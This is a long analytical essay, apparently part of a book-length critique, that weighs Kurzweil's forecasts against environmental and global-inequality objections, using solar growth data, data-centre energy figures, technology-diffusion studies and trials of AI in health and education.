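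If wishful thinking sets the dates, older forecasters should give earlier ones, so that the singularity falls within their lifetimes. Stuart Armstrong, who also organised the scoring of Kurzweil's predictions, and Kaj Sotala tested this in 2012 on a collection of AI forecasts and found no such pattern. More than a third of the forecasters expected human-level AI in 15 to 25 years, whatever their age. This clustering is suspicious in another way, but it does not look like fear of death. Hope also does not explain the forecast of Vinge, who expected superhuman machines just as firmly and thought they might kill everyone.

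Wanting a forecast to be true doesn't make it false. A patient who badly wants a drug to work may be right that it does, and only a trial can show whether it does. Critics have motives too. People who expect to die may find comfort in thinking that living for centuries would be empty. Kurzweil gave dates and quantities that people can check, but The Kenyon Review avoids the issue by saying that anyone who asks whether the Singularity is true has misunderstood prophecy.

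Motives matter where the evidence leaves room for judgement. Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009 about twice as generously as independent volunteers did, which is a good reason to have someone else assess them. The same concern applies to the benefits he promises, since wishful thinking can influence those claims more easily than it can a table of chip prices. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, finds his 2024 book overly idealistic and complains that it neglects the ethical, social and existential problems that the changes it predicts would bring.

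### How people feel about AI in 2026

Twenty years after Eckersley's reply, polls still show little enthusiasm, at least in the United States. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of American adults hold that view, while only 8 per cent say AI is developing too slowly. Our World in Data compared five surveys in November 2026 and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in every one. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73 per cent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that AI could one day threaten human survival.

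These polls support Eckersley's point that the public never chose this future, but they do not show that people would refuse its benefits. Someone can want a cure for cancer and still think that AI companies are moving too fast. Americans are also not typical. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America, so attitudes probably depend more on local circumstances than on a universal human need that technology fails to meet.

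Worry about the future may also harm daily life less than one might expect. In a 1988 Australian survey that Eckersley cites, 53 per cent of people were pessimistic or concerned about the future of humanity. Only 15 per cent of that group said these feelings reduced their enjoyment of life "quite a lot" or "very much".

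## The objection from the environment

Most of the young Australians in Eckersley's poll wanted a greener society than they expected to get. Kurzweil believes technology will produce one without anyone having to consume less. In his 2006 article, he wrote that "pollution will vanish".

When Kurzweil published his book in 2005, fossil fuels supplied 78 per cent of the world's energy, and extracting, moving and burning them caused most air pollution. In it, he expected solar power to replace them, molecular manufacturing to make goods with almost no waste, and tiny machines to clean up the waste from earlier industries. His critics reply that the growth in computing will itself consume energy and materials, and that some of the damage will be permanent by the time those machines exist.

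### Clean factories

The blog post *Ray Kurzweil on future energy* (2005) reprints the book's pages on energy. They describe a factory that fits on a table, needs very little power and recycles its own waste heat. Kurzweil quoted Drexler's view that such factories could even generate electricity. He suggested that the factories take their carbon from carbon dioxide in the air, which would reverse the gas's build-up. He warned against removing so much that the planet cooled.

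A factory could not do both at once. Drexler's factory gets its surplus energy by burning spare hydrogen from its raw material, an organic compound. The carbon in carbon dioxide has already burned, and turning the gas back into carbon takes at least as much energy as the burning released. The air now holds about 300 billion tonnes more carbon than before the Industrial Revolution. Recovering all of it as solid carbon would take about 10²² joules, or roughly 16 years of the world's present energy supply, and would leave about 37 tonnes of carbon for every person alive. Pumping the carbon dioxide underground without splitting it would take far less energy.

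The clean-up technology of 2005, such as very fine water filters and particles that bind toxins, was much simpler than the machines Kurzweil had in mind. It works best on concentrated pollution, such as a factory's waste water, and would do little about plastic fragments scattered across an ocean. Kurzweil hoped that swarms of tiny robots would handle the harder jobs, but nobody has built them. He also conceded that nanoparticles might themselves be toxic.

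The economic argument for clean industry is stronger. A chapter on the environment from the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, argues that people resist green policies because clearing and polluting land has seemed the only way out of poverty. If clean production were also the cheapest, that resistance would collapse. Solar power is the first large test of this idea.

### The solar forecasts

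Kurzweil counts solar power as an information technology, so he expects it to follow his law of accelerating returns. In February 2008 he said that solar use was doubling every two years and would therefore grow a thousandfold in 20, according to Live Science's *Solar Power to Rule in 20 Years, Futurists Say*. "At that rate we'll meet 100 percent of our energy needs in 20 years," he said, or by 2028.

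He repeated the forecast for years. In early 2011 he told the journalist Lauren Feeney that solar supplied half a per cent of the world's energy and needed eight more doublings, or 16 years. He added a couple more doublings for growing demand, which put the date at about 2031. In March 2016, as Solar Power World (2016) reported, he said that the share had reached 2 per cent, "right on schedule", and that six doublings remained, which moved the date to 2028.

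In a reply on the economics site Econlib (2008), a critic doubted that the doubling would last. Solar use would at some point stop doubling every two years unless somebody found a cheap way to use solar power on a large scale, in which case it should double faster. An average of two years per doubling over 20 years would therefore be very lucky. Panels generated about 12 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2008. *Global Electricity Review 2026*, a report from the energy think tank Ember (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026), gives 2,778 TWh for 2025, so output has doubled every 2.2 years on average, close to the predicted two. At the recent pace, output in 2028 will be nearly 500 times the 2008 level, about half the growth Kurzweil predicted.

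But in 2028 solar will supply only about 3 per cent of the world's energy. Most of Kurzweil's error was in the starting point. Solar generated 12 TWh in 2008, about a hundredth of one per cent of the world's energy, so even a thousandfold increase would have raised its share to no more than 10 per cent. His figure for 2016 was also too high. Solar panels generated 256 TWh in 2015, about 1 per cent of electricity and less than 0.2 per cent of all energy, so solar needed about nine more doublings, not six, to supply all the world's energy.

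Kurzweil's forecast on price was more accurate. In 2005 solar power cost about $2.75 a watt, and Nanosolar, a company that closed in 2013, expected to cut that to 50 cents by 2006 with a thin film of nanoparticles. Panels now cost around 10 cents a watt, but nearly all of them are ordinary silicon made in very large factories.

The price of solar panels has fallen far more slowly than the price of computing. In an essay for *The Economist* that Bownds (2024) reprints, Kurzweil wrote that solar cells had become 99.7 per cent cheaper per watt since 1975, while capacity had grown two-million-fold. The price therefore halved about every six years. Engineers can keep shrinking transistors, but a panel cannot collect more energy than the sunlight falling on it provides. The best cells of 2005 already converted 34 per cent of that energy, which leaves room for less than two doublings in efficiency.

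### How many doublings remain

Solar output grew by an average of 27 per cent a year over the past decade and never by less than 21 per cent, according to Fulghum and colleagues. At that average rate, it doubles every 2.9 years. Demand also grew in 2025, by 2.8 per cent for electricity and 1.7 per cent for energy as a whole.

The number of doublings left depends on what solar has to replace. The world used 31,779 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026), and solar's share was 8.7 per cent. Solar's share of all energy was 1.7 per cent, but this figure understates its contribution because it counts all the energy in coal and oil, about two thirds of which escapes as heat, according to Evans and Nam's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* (2026). The middle row of the table therefore assumes that an economy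 running on solar electricity would need a third of today's total energy.

| What solar would have to supply | Share in 2025 | Doublings left | All of it, if doubling continues | Half of it, on an S-curve | 90% of it, on an S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All electricity | 8.7% | 3.5 | 2037 | 2035 | 2045 |
| A third of the energy supply | 5% | 4.3 | 2038 | 2038 | 2047 |
| The whole energy supply | 1.7% | 5.9 | 2043 | 2043 | 2053 |

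The last two columns are more realistic, because a share cannot exceed 100 per cent. On an S-curve, solar's percentage growth rate is proportional to the part of the market it has not yet won, so it falls as solar's share rises. If growth starts at today's rate, solar reaches half the market at about the time steady doubling would have brought it to 100 per cent.

Solar growth slows partly because panels meet midday demand first. pv magazine's *Battery boom brings round-the-clock solar closer, Ember says* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 solar met more than 25 per cent of world electricity demand around midday and almost none between 8 p.m. and 5 a.m. In Chile it met 71 per cent at midday. Once panels cover a country's midday demand, another panel adds little unless someone can store its output or shift demand to midday.

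Batteries are relieving this limit. The average cost of installing them fell 95 per cent between 2010 and 2025, to $140 per kilowatt-hour. The batteries due to be installed in 2026 could shift 34 per cent of the daily output of that year's new solar capacity to other hours, up from 4 per cent in 2021. This fits Kurzweil's picture of successive S-curves. Storing summer sunlight for winter is harder, and so is running ships and steelworks on electricity. Electricity supplies only about 22 per cent of the energy that end users consume.

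Kurzweil wrote in the 2024 essay that solar did not yet dominate because of the cost of panels and storage. He expected AI to find better materials by searching billions of chemical combinations in simulation. That could help with batteries, but it would do less about power lines, planning permission and old boilers, which also hold solar back.

### Does the delay matter?

A 15-year error is forgivable in most of Kurzweil's forecasts, but it matters more for climate change because carbon dioxide accumulates. The world emits about 38 billion tonnes a year from energy and industry, so at that rate a 15-year delay in ending fossil fuel use would add 570 billion tonnes. By the best estimate of the UN's climate panel, that would cause about a quarter of a degree of extra warming.

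Kurzweil did not expect a delay. In an interview excerpted by Boing Boing (2010), he dismissed predictions of mass death from climate change as "linear thinking". A year later he told Feeney that there was "plenty of time", because most energy would come from renewable sources within 10 years, or certainly within 15 or 20. When she asked about political gridlock, he answered that exponential growth had continued through two world wars and the Great Depression, and that people would choose solar for its price.

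The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* that solar provided more than a quarter of the growth in the world's energy supply in 2025. But coal, oil and gas also reached record highs that year, and fossil fuels still made up 86 per cent of that supply. Cheap solar power competes easily with new coal plants but has a harder time displacing existing ones, because their owners have already paid for them and now only have to buy the coal.

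### What computing uses

In *Ray Kurzweil, Evangelist of Techno-Immortality* (Resilience, 2024), a review of Kurzweil's latest book, the journalist Andrew Nikiforuk accuses him of dismissing the energy question "with a wave of the hand". According to a study Nikiforuk cites, computing and communications could account for 14 per cent of global carbon emissions by 2040. Sarosiek also complains that Kurzweil neglects physical and energy limits. The charge is unfair to Kurzweil's 2005 book, which spends several pages on energy. The 14 per cent figure comes from extending a growth trend for two decades, much as Kurzweil does.

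Present use is much smaller. Evans and Nam report that data centres used 788 TWh in 2025, about 2.5 per cent of the world's electricity and half a per cent of its energy. Their use rose by 130 TWh, or 20 per cent, in a year, while solar output rose by 636 TWh, almost five times as much. The title of Scientific American's *AI’s Power Needs Will Destroy the Renewable Energy Revolution* therefore greatly overstates what has happened so far, though data centres already use about a fifth of Ireland's electricity. If their use kept growing by 20 per cent a year until 2045, they would need 29,000 TWh, almost as much electricity as the world uses now.

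Judging by Ember's figures, electricity generation causes about 14 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions a year. If data centres run on an average mix of power, their share is about 350 million tonnes, or roughly 1 per cent of the world's emissions from energy. The IEA's estimate for 2024 was only 180 million tonnes, because it counted 415 TWh of electricity, while the Energy Institute, which supplied Evans and Nam's data, counted about 660 TWh. Estimates of data centres' electricity use are evidently still uncertain.

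The IEA estimated in 2025 that data centres consume about 560 billion litres of water a year, including the water their power stations use. That is well under 0.1 per cent of the fresh water people use worldwide, although it can matter a great deal to a dry town with a large data centre. Kurzweil told Feeney that the world has plenty of water, most of it dirty and polluted, and that cheap energy would make it usable. His answer works well here, and it extends to salt water, since desalinating 560 billion litres of seawater takes about 2 TWh, a tiny fraction of the electricity data centres already use.

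He has a reasonable answer on land too. In Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil: Solar Will Power the World in 16 Years*, he said that the panels would fit on a few per cent of the world's unused deserts. This is consistent with the area that solar farms would need to replace the entire present energy supply, which is about the size of Turkey. However, deserts have wildlife, and most people live far from them.

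Minerals are harder to assess. Chips, cables and batteries need copper, gallium and lithium, and mining them destroys land and pollutes rivers. Kurzweil expects AI to find ways to replace rare elements with common ones such as silicon and carbon. Battery makers have already replaced much of their cobalt with iron, but copper is difficult to replace because few materials conduct electricity as well for the price.

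### The rebound effect

Kurzweil expected computers to become about a trillion times more energy-efficient. Reversible computing would cut energy use by a factor of up to a billion, and smaller components by another factor of a thousand. He conceded that the amount of computing would grow even faster, but thought efficiency would "largely offset" the increase.

The economist William Stanley Jevons described the problem with such hopes in 1865. More efficient steam engines had made steam power cheaper, so people found more uses for it, and Britain's use of coal had not fallen. Economists call this the *rebound effect*. Its size depends on how strongly demand responds to price, the same elasticity that Quiggin considered for computing. Suppose efficiency rises tenfold and the cost of each task falls to a tenth. If the elasticity is 0.5, people do 3.2 times as much and total energy use drops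 by 68 per cent. If it is 1.2, they do 16 times as much and energy use rises by 58 per cent.

The rebound is modest for many ordinary uses. A 2007 review by Steve Sorrell for the UK Energy Research Centre found that for heating and driving in rich countries, it usually cancels less than 30 per cent of the energy saving. People with better insulation turn the heating up a little, but only until their homes are comfortable.

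Demand for computing, unlike demand for warmth, shows no sign of levelling off. The ENIAC drew roughly 150 kilowatts. Computing has since become ten trillion times more efficient, yet today's data centres together draw an average of 90 million kilowatts. Most of their work would be unaffordable without that gain. A further trillionfold gain could therefore easily increase total energy use, unless the price of energy or a limit on emissions holds it back.

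### What AI could save

AI can also reduce emissions elsewhere, for example by forecasting the wind for grid operators or finding leaks in gas pipes. The IEA estimated in 2025 that widespread use of existing AI applications could save about 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2035. It expected data centres to emit 0.3 to 0.5 billion tonnes a year by then. The economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues estimated the same year that AI could save 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 in electricity, food and road transport, while running it would add 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes.

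On either estimate, the possible savings are larger than the emissions from data centres, but the emissions are much more certain. Data centres produce emissions however they are used, whereas a saving requires a factory or household to adopt the new method and not spend the money it saves on something equally polluting. The IEA saw no momentum towards adoption on the scale it had assumed. If data centres emit 350 million tonnes, a quarter of the IEA's potential savings would be needed to offset that. This is plausible, but even the full 1.4 billion tonnes would be only about 4 per cent of the world's emissions from energy.

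### The limits Kurzweil accepts

Kurzweil calls the general objection about resources the "criticism from Malthus", after the economist who warned that population would outgrow the food supply. *Responses to contrarianism in AI* reprints his answer from the 2005 book. He agrees that exponential growth must end, but argues that the limits of computing are so distant that the Singularity will come first.

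Kurzweil calculates the limit for a computer that weighs one kilogram. It has about 10²⁵ atoms, which could store 10²⁷ bits. If each bit changed 10¹⁵ times a second, the computer could perform 10⁴² calculations per second, or 10¹⁶ times the capacity of all human brains. He estimates that the matter and energy of the solar system could support at least 10⁷⁰ calculations per second. He also accepts a limit on heat. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas estimated that people could release about 10¹⁵ watts on Earth without upsetting the climate that present life depends on.

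The heat limit is much closer than the others. The world now uses about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, a fiftieth of Freitas's figure. At the present growth rate of 1.7 per cent a year, energy use would reach the limit in about 235 years. If it grew by 15 per cent a year, in step with the fastest economic growth Amodei considers possible, it would reach the limit in 28 years. Solar panels on the ground would ease the problem because most of the sunlight they use would have warmed the Earth anyway, but fusion reactors and power beamed from space would add new heat.

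In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson grants that Kurzweil knows every exponential eventually flattens, but criticizes him for expecting today's trends to continue until they meet fundamental physical limits. Trends often stop much sooner. The sunlight reaching the Earth, for example, would allow thousands of times more solar power than people use today, yet growth can stall in a sunny country as soon as midday demand is met.

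Kurzweil's numbers also cover only computing. A bit can be almost as small as an atom, but a person still needs about 2,000 kilocalories of food a day, and forests still need land. He told Feeney that robots would grow crops in stacked indoor farms and that factories would produce meat from animal cells. Indoor crops need artificial light, so they save land but use far more energy.

### Damage that lasts

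Later inventions cannot simply undo an extinction. In 2019 IPBES, an intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, estimated that about a million species were at risk of extinction, many within decades. It ranked changes in how people use land and sea as the largest cause, ahead of climate change and pollution. Species could therefore keep dying out even if pollution ended.

Kurzweil might reply that superintelligent machines could recreate lost species from their DNA. That would work only for species whose DNA someone had preserved, and biologists have not named most of the species alive today. A recreated animal would also need its habitat, and often a parent to learn from.

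Meat grown in factories is a better answer because it addresses the main cause. Farming covers nearly half of the world's habitable land, most of it for livestock. If cultured meat became cheaper than farmed meat, much of that land could return to forest or grassland. So far companies sell it only in small amounts in a few countries, and farmers are still clearing tropical forest for cattle.

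## The objection from global inequality

Even if the abundance Kurzweil predicts arrives, it may reach only people who are already rich. He answered this objection in a chapter on his critics in his 2005 book.

### Expensive, then almost free

Kurzweil describes four stages in the development of an information technology. At first it works badly, and only the rich can afford it. Then it works somewhat better and is merely expensive. Next it works well and is cheap, and finally it works extremely well and costs almost nothing. His example is the mobile phone. In a film of the mid-1990s, a portable phone marked its owner as rich or powerful, and ten years later phones were common in rural China. In *Potential for the elite to dominate the singularity*, Kurzweil told a worried reader that "by the time a technology is perfected it is almost free" and that the price of information technology falls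 by about half each year.

Kurzweil estimated in 2005 that a technology took about ten years to go from expensive to cheap and universal. He expected this lag to shrink to five years by 2015 and to two or three by 2025.

### Phones and the internet

Mobile phones are good evidence for Kurzweil's case. The first handheld model went on sale in the United States in the early 1980s for almost $4,000. The UN's agency for digital technologies, ITU (2026), estimates that 84 per cent of people aged ten and over now own a mobile phone, and that 6.3 billion people, or 76 per cent of the world, use the internet.

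The poorest countries are much further behind than his timetable allows.

| ITU estimate for 2026 | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| People who use the internet | 93% | 32% |
| People aged 10 and over who own a mobile phone | Over 95% | 57% |
| People within reach of a 5G network | 86% | 4% |
| Mobile data per subscription each month | 20 GB | 3.4 GB |

Phone companies opened the first 5G networks to the public in 2019, so a lag of two to five years should be over by now.

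Price explains more of the gap in internet use than lack of coverage does, since 97 per cent of people live within reach of at least a 3G signal. In the median country among the 40 or so that the UN classes as least developed, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1 per cent of average income. At that rate, an average American would pay about $5,000 a year. The worldwide median is 1.2 per cent, so data has become cheap for most people, but whether it is "almost free" depends on the customer's income as well as the technology.

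### The price of AIDS drugs

Kurzweil also used AIDS drugs as an example, since he counts medicine as an information technology. He wrote that treatment had once cost tens of thousands of dollars a year and that by 2005 it was approaching $100 in Africa. He called it tragic that rich countries had not shared the drugs sooner.

The dates don't fit Kurzweil's four stages. From 1996, combinations of three drugs made HIV, until then usually fatal, a manageable illness. The treatment already worked well, yet in 2000 it still cost $10,000 to $15,000 a year. In February 2001, the Indian company Cipla offered a three-drug combination to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 a year. The price fell almost at once, with no change in the drugs, whereas at Kurzweil's rate of one halving a year the same fall would have taken about five years.

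Cipla could do this because Indian law then allowed patents on methods of making a medicine but not on the medicine itself. Political pressure also did much to widen access. Thirty-nine drug companies had sued the South African government over a law that let it import cheaper medicines, but they dropped the case in April 2001 after worldwide protests. That November, World Trade Organization members agreed that patent rules should not stop countries from protecting public health. The Global Fund and the American programme PEPFAR then bought drugs for patients who could not have paid even the lower price. At the end of 2003, about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were receiving treatment. More than 30 million people worldwide now do, and the standard combination costs around $40 a year.

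Kurzweil was right that the drugs could become very cheap. But they stayed expensive for years after they were known to work, and millions of people died in the meantime. Treatment still depends on donors. When the United States froze its foreign aid in January 2025, clinics in several African countries had to close or cut services.

### Who uses AI

Chatbots seem to have skipped the expensive stage, since the basic versions have been free from the start. According to *The Next Great Divergence*, a December 2025 report from the UN Development Programme, AI gained 1.2 billion users in three years, and nearly 70 per cent of them live in developing countries.

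Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people who use generative AI. The table combines figures from two Microsoft reports, *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), and a Chinese news report on the latest update, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
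|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the divide as widening, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed. On an S-curve, the gap between a leader and a follower widens for a while even if the follower later catches up completely. At its recent pace, the South would reach the North's present level in roughly three to four years, close to the lag Kurzweil predicted.

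The average for the South hides much larger differences, because it combines big middle-income countries with very poor ones. In some rich countries two people in three use AI tools, while in many low-income countries close to 5 per cent do. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet connection or computing they would need to use AI. Language also matters. In Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little text online, fewer people use AI than income and internet access would predict.

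These numbers are rough. Digital Today explains that Microsoft starts with usage data from its own products and adjusts for the devices people have and their internet access, so the estimates are probably weakest where few people use those products. The estimates also count anyone who used AI during the period, whether for one question or eight hours a day.

### Arriving late and using less

That last limitation matters because a technology can reach a country quickly and still do little there. Suppose two countries get the telephone ten years apart, and each ends up with one phone for every two people. The later country's loss is temporary. If it instead gets the telephone in the same year as the other but never has more than one for every fifty people, its loss is permanent.

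*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) measures gaps in both when technologies arrive and how intensively they are used, covering 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. The paper plots how use of each technology grew in each country. A late start shifts the curve to the right, and less intensive use shifts it down. The average lag between invention and arrival was 42 years, but it fell from 130 years for mechanised spindles, invented in 1779, to six for the internet. It fell faster in poor countries than in rich ones, so the gap in arrival times narrowed, as Kurzweil would expect.

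The gap in intensity grew. On average, non-Western countries used a technology about 47 per cent as intensively as Western ones, allowing for the fact that poorer countries buy less of everything. The average country in the sample reached about 83 per cent of the Western level for spindles, 27 per cent for cars, 48 per cent for mobile phones and 47 per cent for the internet.

In 1820 average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times. When Comin and Mestieri put these patterns into a model of economic growth, differences in the spread of technology accounted for about three quarters of that increase. Late arrival explained much of the widening in the nineteenth century, but in the twentieth the cause was the growing difference in how intensively countries used technology. Kurzweil's reply is mainly about how soon a technology arrives, so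 it does not address the difference in use, which contributed more to the income gap during the last century.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a newer study by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo from the World Intellectual Property Organization, has more hopeful results. It added solar and wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. For technologies invented before 1990, it again found that newer inventions had wider gaps in intensity of use. For those invented since, the gap narrowed, and developing countries reached 135 per cent of the rich countries' level for 4G.

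But all three of the post-1990 inventions are mobile networks, and the data count people who live within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. The world has nearly finished adopting 3G by that measure, while two thirds of people in low-income countries are offline. The study measures internet adoption by use, and Fink and colleagues put developing countries at only about 44 per cent of the rich countries' level.

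### Using a machine and owning it

A person can use a technology every day and receive none of the income it produces. In the second quarter of 2026, 64 per cent of working-age people in Singapore used AI, compared with 33 per cent in the United States, which ranked only 21st. But the United States and China together have about 86 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity. American companies also design most of the leading AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest patterns.

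Kurzweil accepts part of this objection. When PBS asked whether the gap between rich and poor would close, he said that incomes would still vary and that people would spend them on intellectual property, though many open-source designs would also be available for free. Everyone could then print a decent shirt at home, but the income would go to the owners of the designs that people still paid for.

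The essay *Nanofactories, Gang Wars, and “Feelies”* suggests that inequality might diminish if molecular manufacturing let people copy "the very engines of productivity" cheaply and distribute them widely. Some AI models are already a partial equivalent, since anyone may download, adapt and run them without paying the developer. A university in Nairobi can have its own copy of a capable model, but it still has to buy imported chips and find reliable power to run it for many people at once.

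### How AI could widen the gap

Most countries that grew rich after 1950 began by exporting goods made with cheap labour. South Korea and China made clothes, toys and electronics for foreign customers, then used the earnings and experience to move into more difficult work. Low wages gave them an advantage over rich countries. A machine costs about the same everywhere, so that advantage shrinks as machines do more of the work.

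Call centres and back offices in the Philippines earned about $38 billion in 2024, mostly from foreign clients, and employed some 1.8 million people. If those clients gave half the work to AI at a tenth of the price, the Philippines would lose $19 billion a year, or about 4 per cent of its economy. The clients would save $17 billion, and AI companies, probably American ones, would collect the other $2 billion. World output would rise if the workers found anything else useful to do. The Philippines could therefore become poorer even as the world produced more and Filipinos had free chatbots.

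Investment could make the loss worse. Cristian Alonso and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund modelled a rich and a poor country in "Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?" (2020). In their model, robots save more money where wages are high, so investors move their capital to the rich country. The poor country also specialises in goods made by unskilled workers, and the price of these goods falls as robots become able to make them. Its income falls behind the rich country's and can even shrink for a time.

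Governments could soften the effect of job losses within a country by taxing the owners of the machines. The US government could tax an AI company's profits and spend the money on Americans who had lost their jobs, but no authority has the power to do the same for workers in Manila. Kurzweil's reply that prices will fall does little to answer this objection, because falling prices don't help people much if their incomes fall too.

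There is little evidence so far that AI is ending the demand for cheap labour. Adidas opened highly automated shoe factories in Germany and the United States in the late 2010s, then closed both within a few years and took the technology to its suppliers in Asia. The IMF estimated in 2024 that AI could affect 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies but only 26 per cent in low-income ones. China Daily's *AI impacts on developing nations gauged* (2026) reports a similar finding from the World Bank, along with higher barriers to benefiting from AI in developing countries. A farm worker whom AI cannot replace may therefore also gain little from it.

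International bodies mostly present divergence as a risk that governments can still avoid. UNDP estimates that AI could add about two percentage points to annual growth, but warns that countries with good connectivity, skills and computing will capture more of the gains. It compares the danger to the nineteenth century, when industrial countries pulled away from the rest. UNDP exaggerates the contrast by saying there was "almost no income gap" between regions in 1800, since Western incomes were already nearly twice as high as those elsewhere in 1820, but the gap certainly widened later. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* found that the gap in health, schooling and income between the most and least developed countries had grown for four years in a row, before AI could have had much influence on it.

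The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* recommends what it calls "small AI", cheap tools for particular jobs that work by text message or voice call on a basic phone. The Bank argues that poor countries do not need to build the largest models, but do need to adapt foreign tools to local languages and needs. This advice deals much better with how countries use AI than with who owns it. A country that follows it could have better clinics and schools and still send a growing share of its income to foreign AI companies.

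### Whose future is it?

Other critics object to who is choosing the future. The best-known version of this objection is in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded an AI research institute outside the large companies, and the philosopher Émile Torres. TESCREAL is an acronym for transhumanism, the movement to enhance people through technology, and six related schools of thought, including the belief in a coming Singularity. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas inspired the race to build artificial general intelligence and that the race mainly benefits the people running it.

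Gebru and Torres argue that builders can test a bridge or a translation program because they know what it is for, but nobody can write a specification for a machine meant to do everything. They want developers to build systems with defined purposes instead. They also argue that if a machine is supposed to deliver utopia, almost any present harm looks small, and that the people harmed are seldom those who would own the machine.

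Gebru and Torres also trace the movement back to eugenics. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, later became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. They argue that the movement still ranks people by intelligence, as eugenicists did.

The history is the weakest part of the argument, because the origin of an idea doesn't show who will benefit from a machine. A vaccine, for example, protects a child whatever its inventor believed. In 2023, the sociologist James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh objected that an earlier version of the argument treats people who disagree with one another as a single movement. They also pointed out that transhumanism has a left wing that wants governments to guarantee everyone access to enhancement.

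The evidence is stronger for the complaint about costs. *TIME* reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI paid their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour for the work, though Sama said this also had to cover its other expenses. The workers helped make a valuable product safer but own no share of it.

In 2004, *Foreign Policy* asked the political scientist Francis Fukuyama to name the world's most dangerous idea, and he chose transhumanism. He thought it might damage equality first. If some people made themselves superior, they might claim superior rights, and he expected that citizens of the poorest countries would be unable to get the benefits. Vinge similarly feared an enhanced elite.

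Kurzweil would answer that enhancements, too, will soon be cheap. But the faster a technology improves, the more a short delay matters. If the power of an enhancement doubles every year and the poor get each version ten years late, the rich always have enhancements about 1,000 times as powerful. Cutting the delay to two and a half years reduces their lead to less than sixfold, but it rises to more than 13-fold if the doubling time also shrinks to eight months, as Kurzweil's formula for computing implies by mid-century. An older version of a medicine may be good enough, but being permanently several times weaker in a competition for jobs or political power could be disastrous.

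### What poor countries could gain

The best reply to these critics is that people in places with too few doctors and teachers have more to gain from AI. A program that reads X-rays, for example, is more useful to people who can't see a doctor. For its 2025 report, UNDP surveyed people in countries with low and medium levels of development, and about 70 per cent expected AI to make them more productive. Eckersley's young Australians were much warier of technical fixes.

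Peter MacPherson and colleagues tested such a program in Malawi, in a randomised trial published in 2021 of 1,462 adults who had come to a clinic with a cough. One group received the usual care. Another was offered an HIV test and a chest X-ray that a computer checked for tuberculosis. Patients with tuberculosis typically began treatment after one day in the group offered the tests, compared with 11 days in the group given the usual care. Few participants had the disease, so the estimate is imprecise.

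Language models have less evidence behind them. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, studied nearly 40,000 patient visits. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians whose software warned them of possible mistakes made 16 per cent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment. Patients did not report a significantly better recovery, and OpenAI had an interest in the result.

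In schools, how teachers and pupils use a technology has mattered more than whether they have it. Peru gave laptops to children in hundreds of rural schools, and a randomised study found no improvement in their mathematics or reading after 15 months. In Delhi, by contrast, Karthik Muralidharan and colleagues offered pupils places at after-school centres where software matched the work to each child's level. In four and a half months, pupils who won a place by lottery gained 0.37 standard deviations in mathematics, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 64th percentile.

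In a 2024 World Bank trial in Benin City, Nigeria, secondary pupils practised English with a chatbot after school for six weeks. Their English scores rose by about 0.23 standard deviations compared with pupils who had not been offered a place. Some of that gain may have come from the extra lessons, since the other pupils had none. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found a possible harm in a Turkish high school. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did much better while they had it, but then scored 17 per cent lower than their classmates in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the problem.

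The Nigerian pupils used the chatbot in computer rooms, where a teacher guided each session and gave them starting prompts. Programmes like that need trained staff, electricity and a working connection. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists skills, power and connectivity among the things that limit AI in poorer countries.
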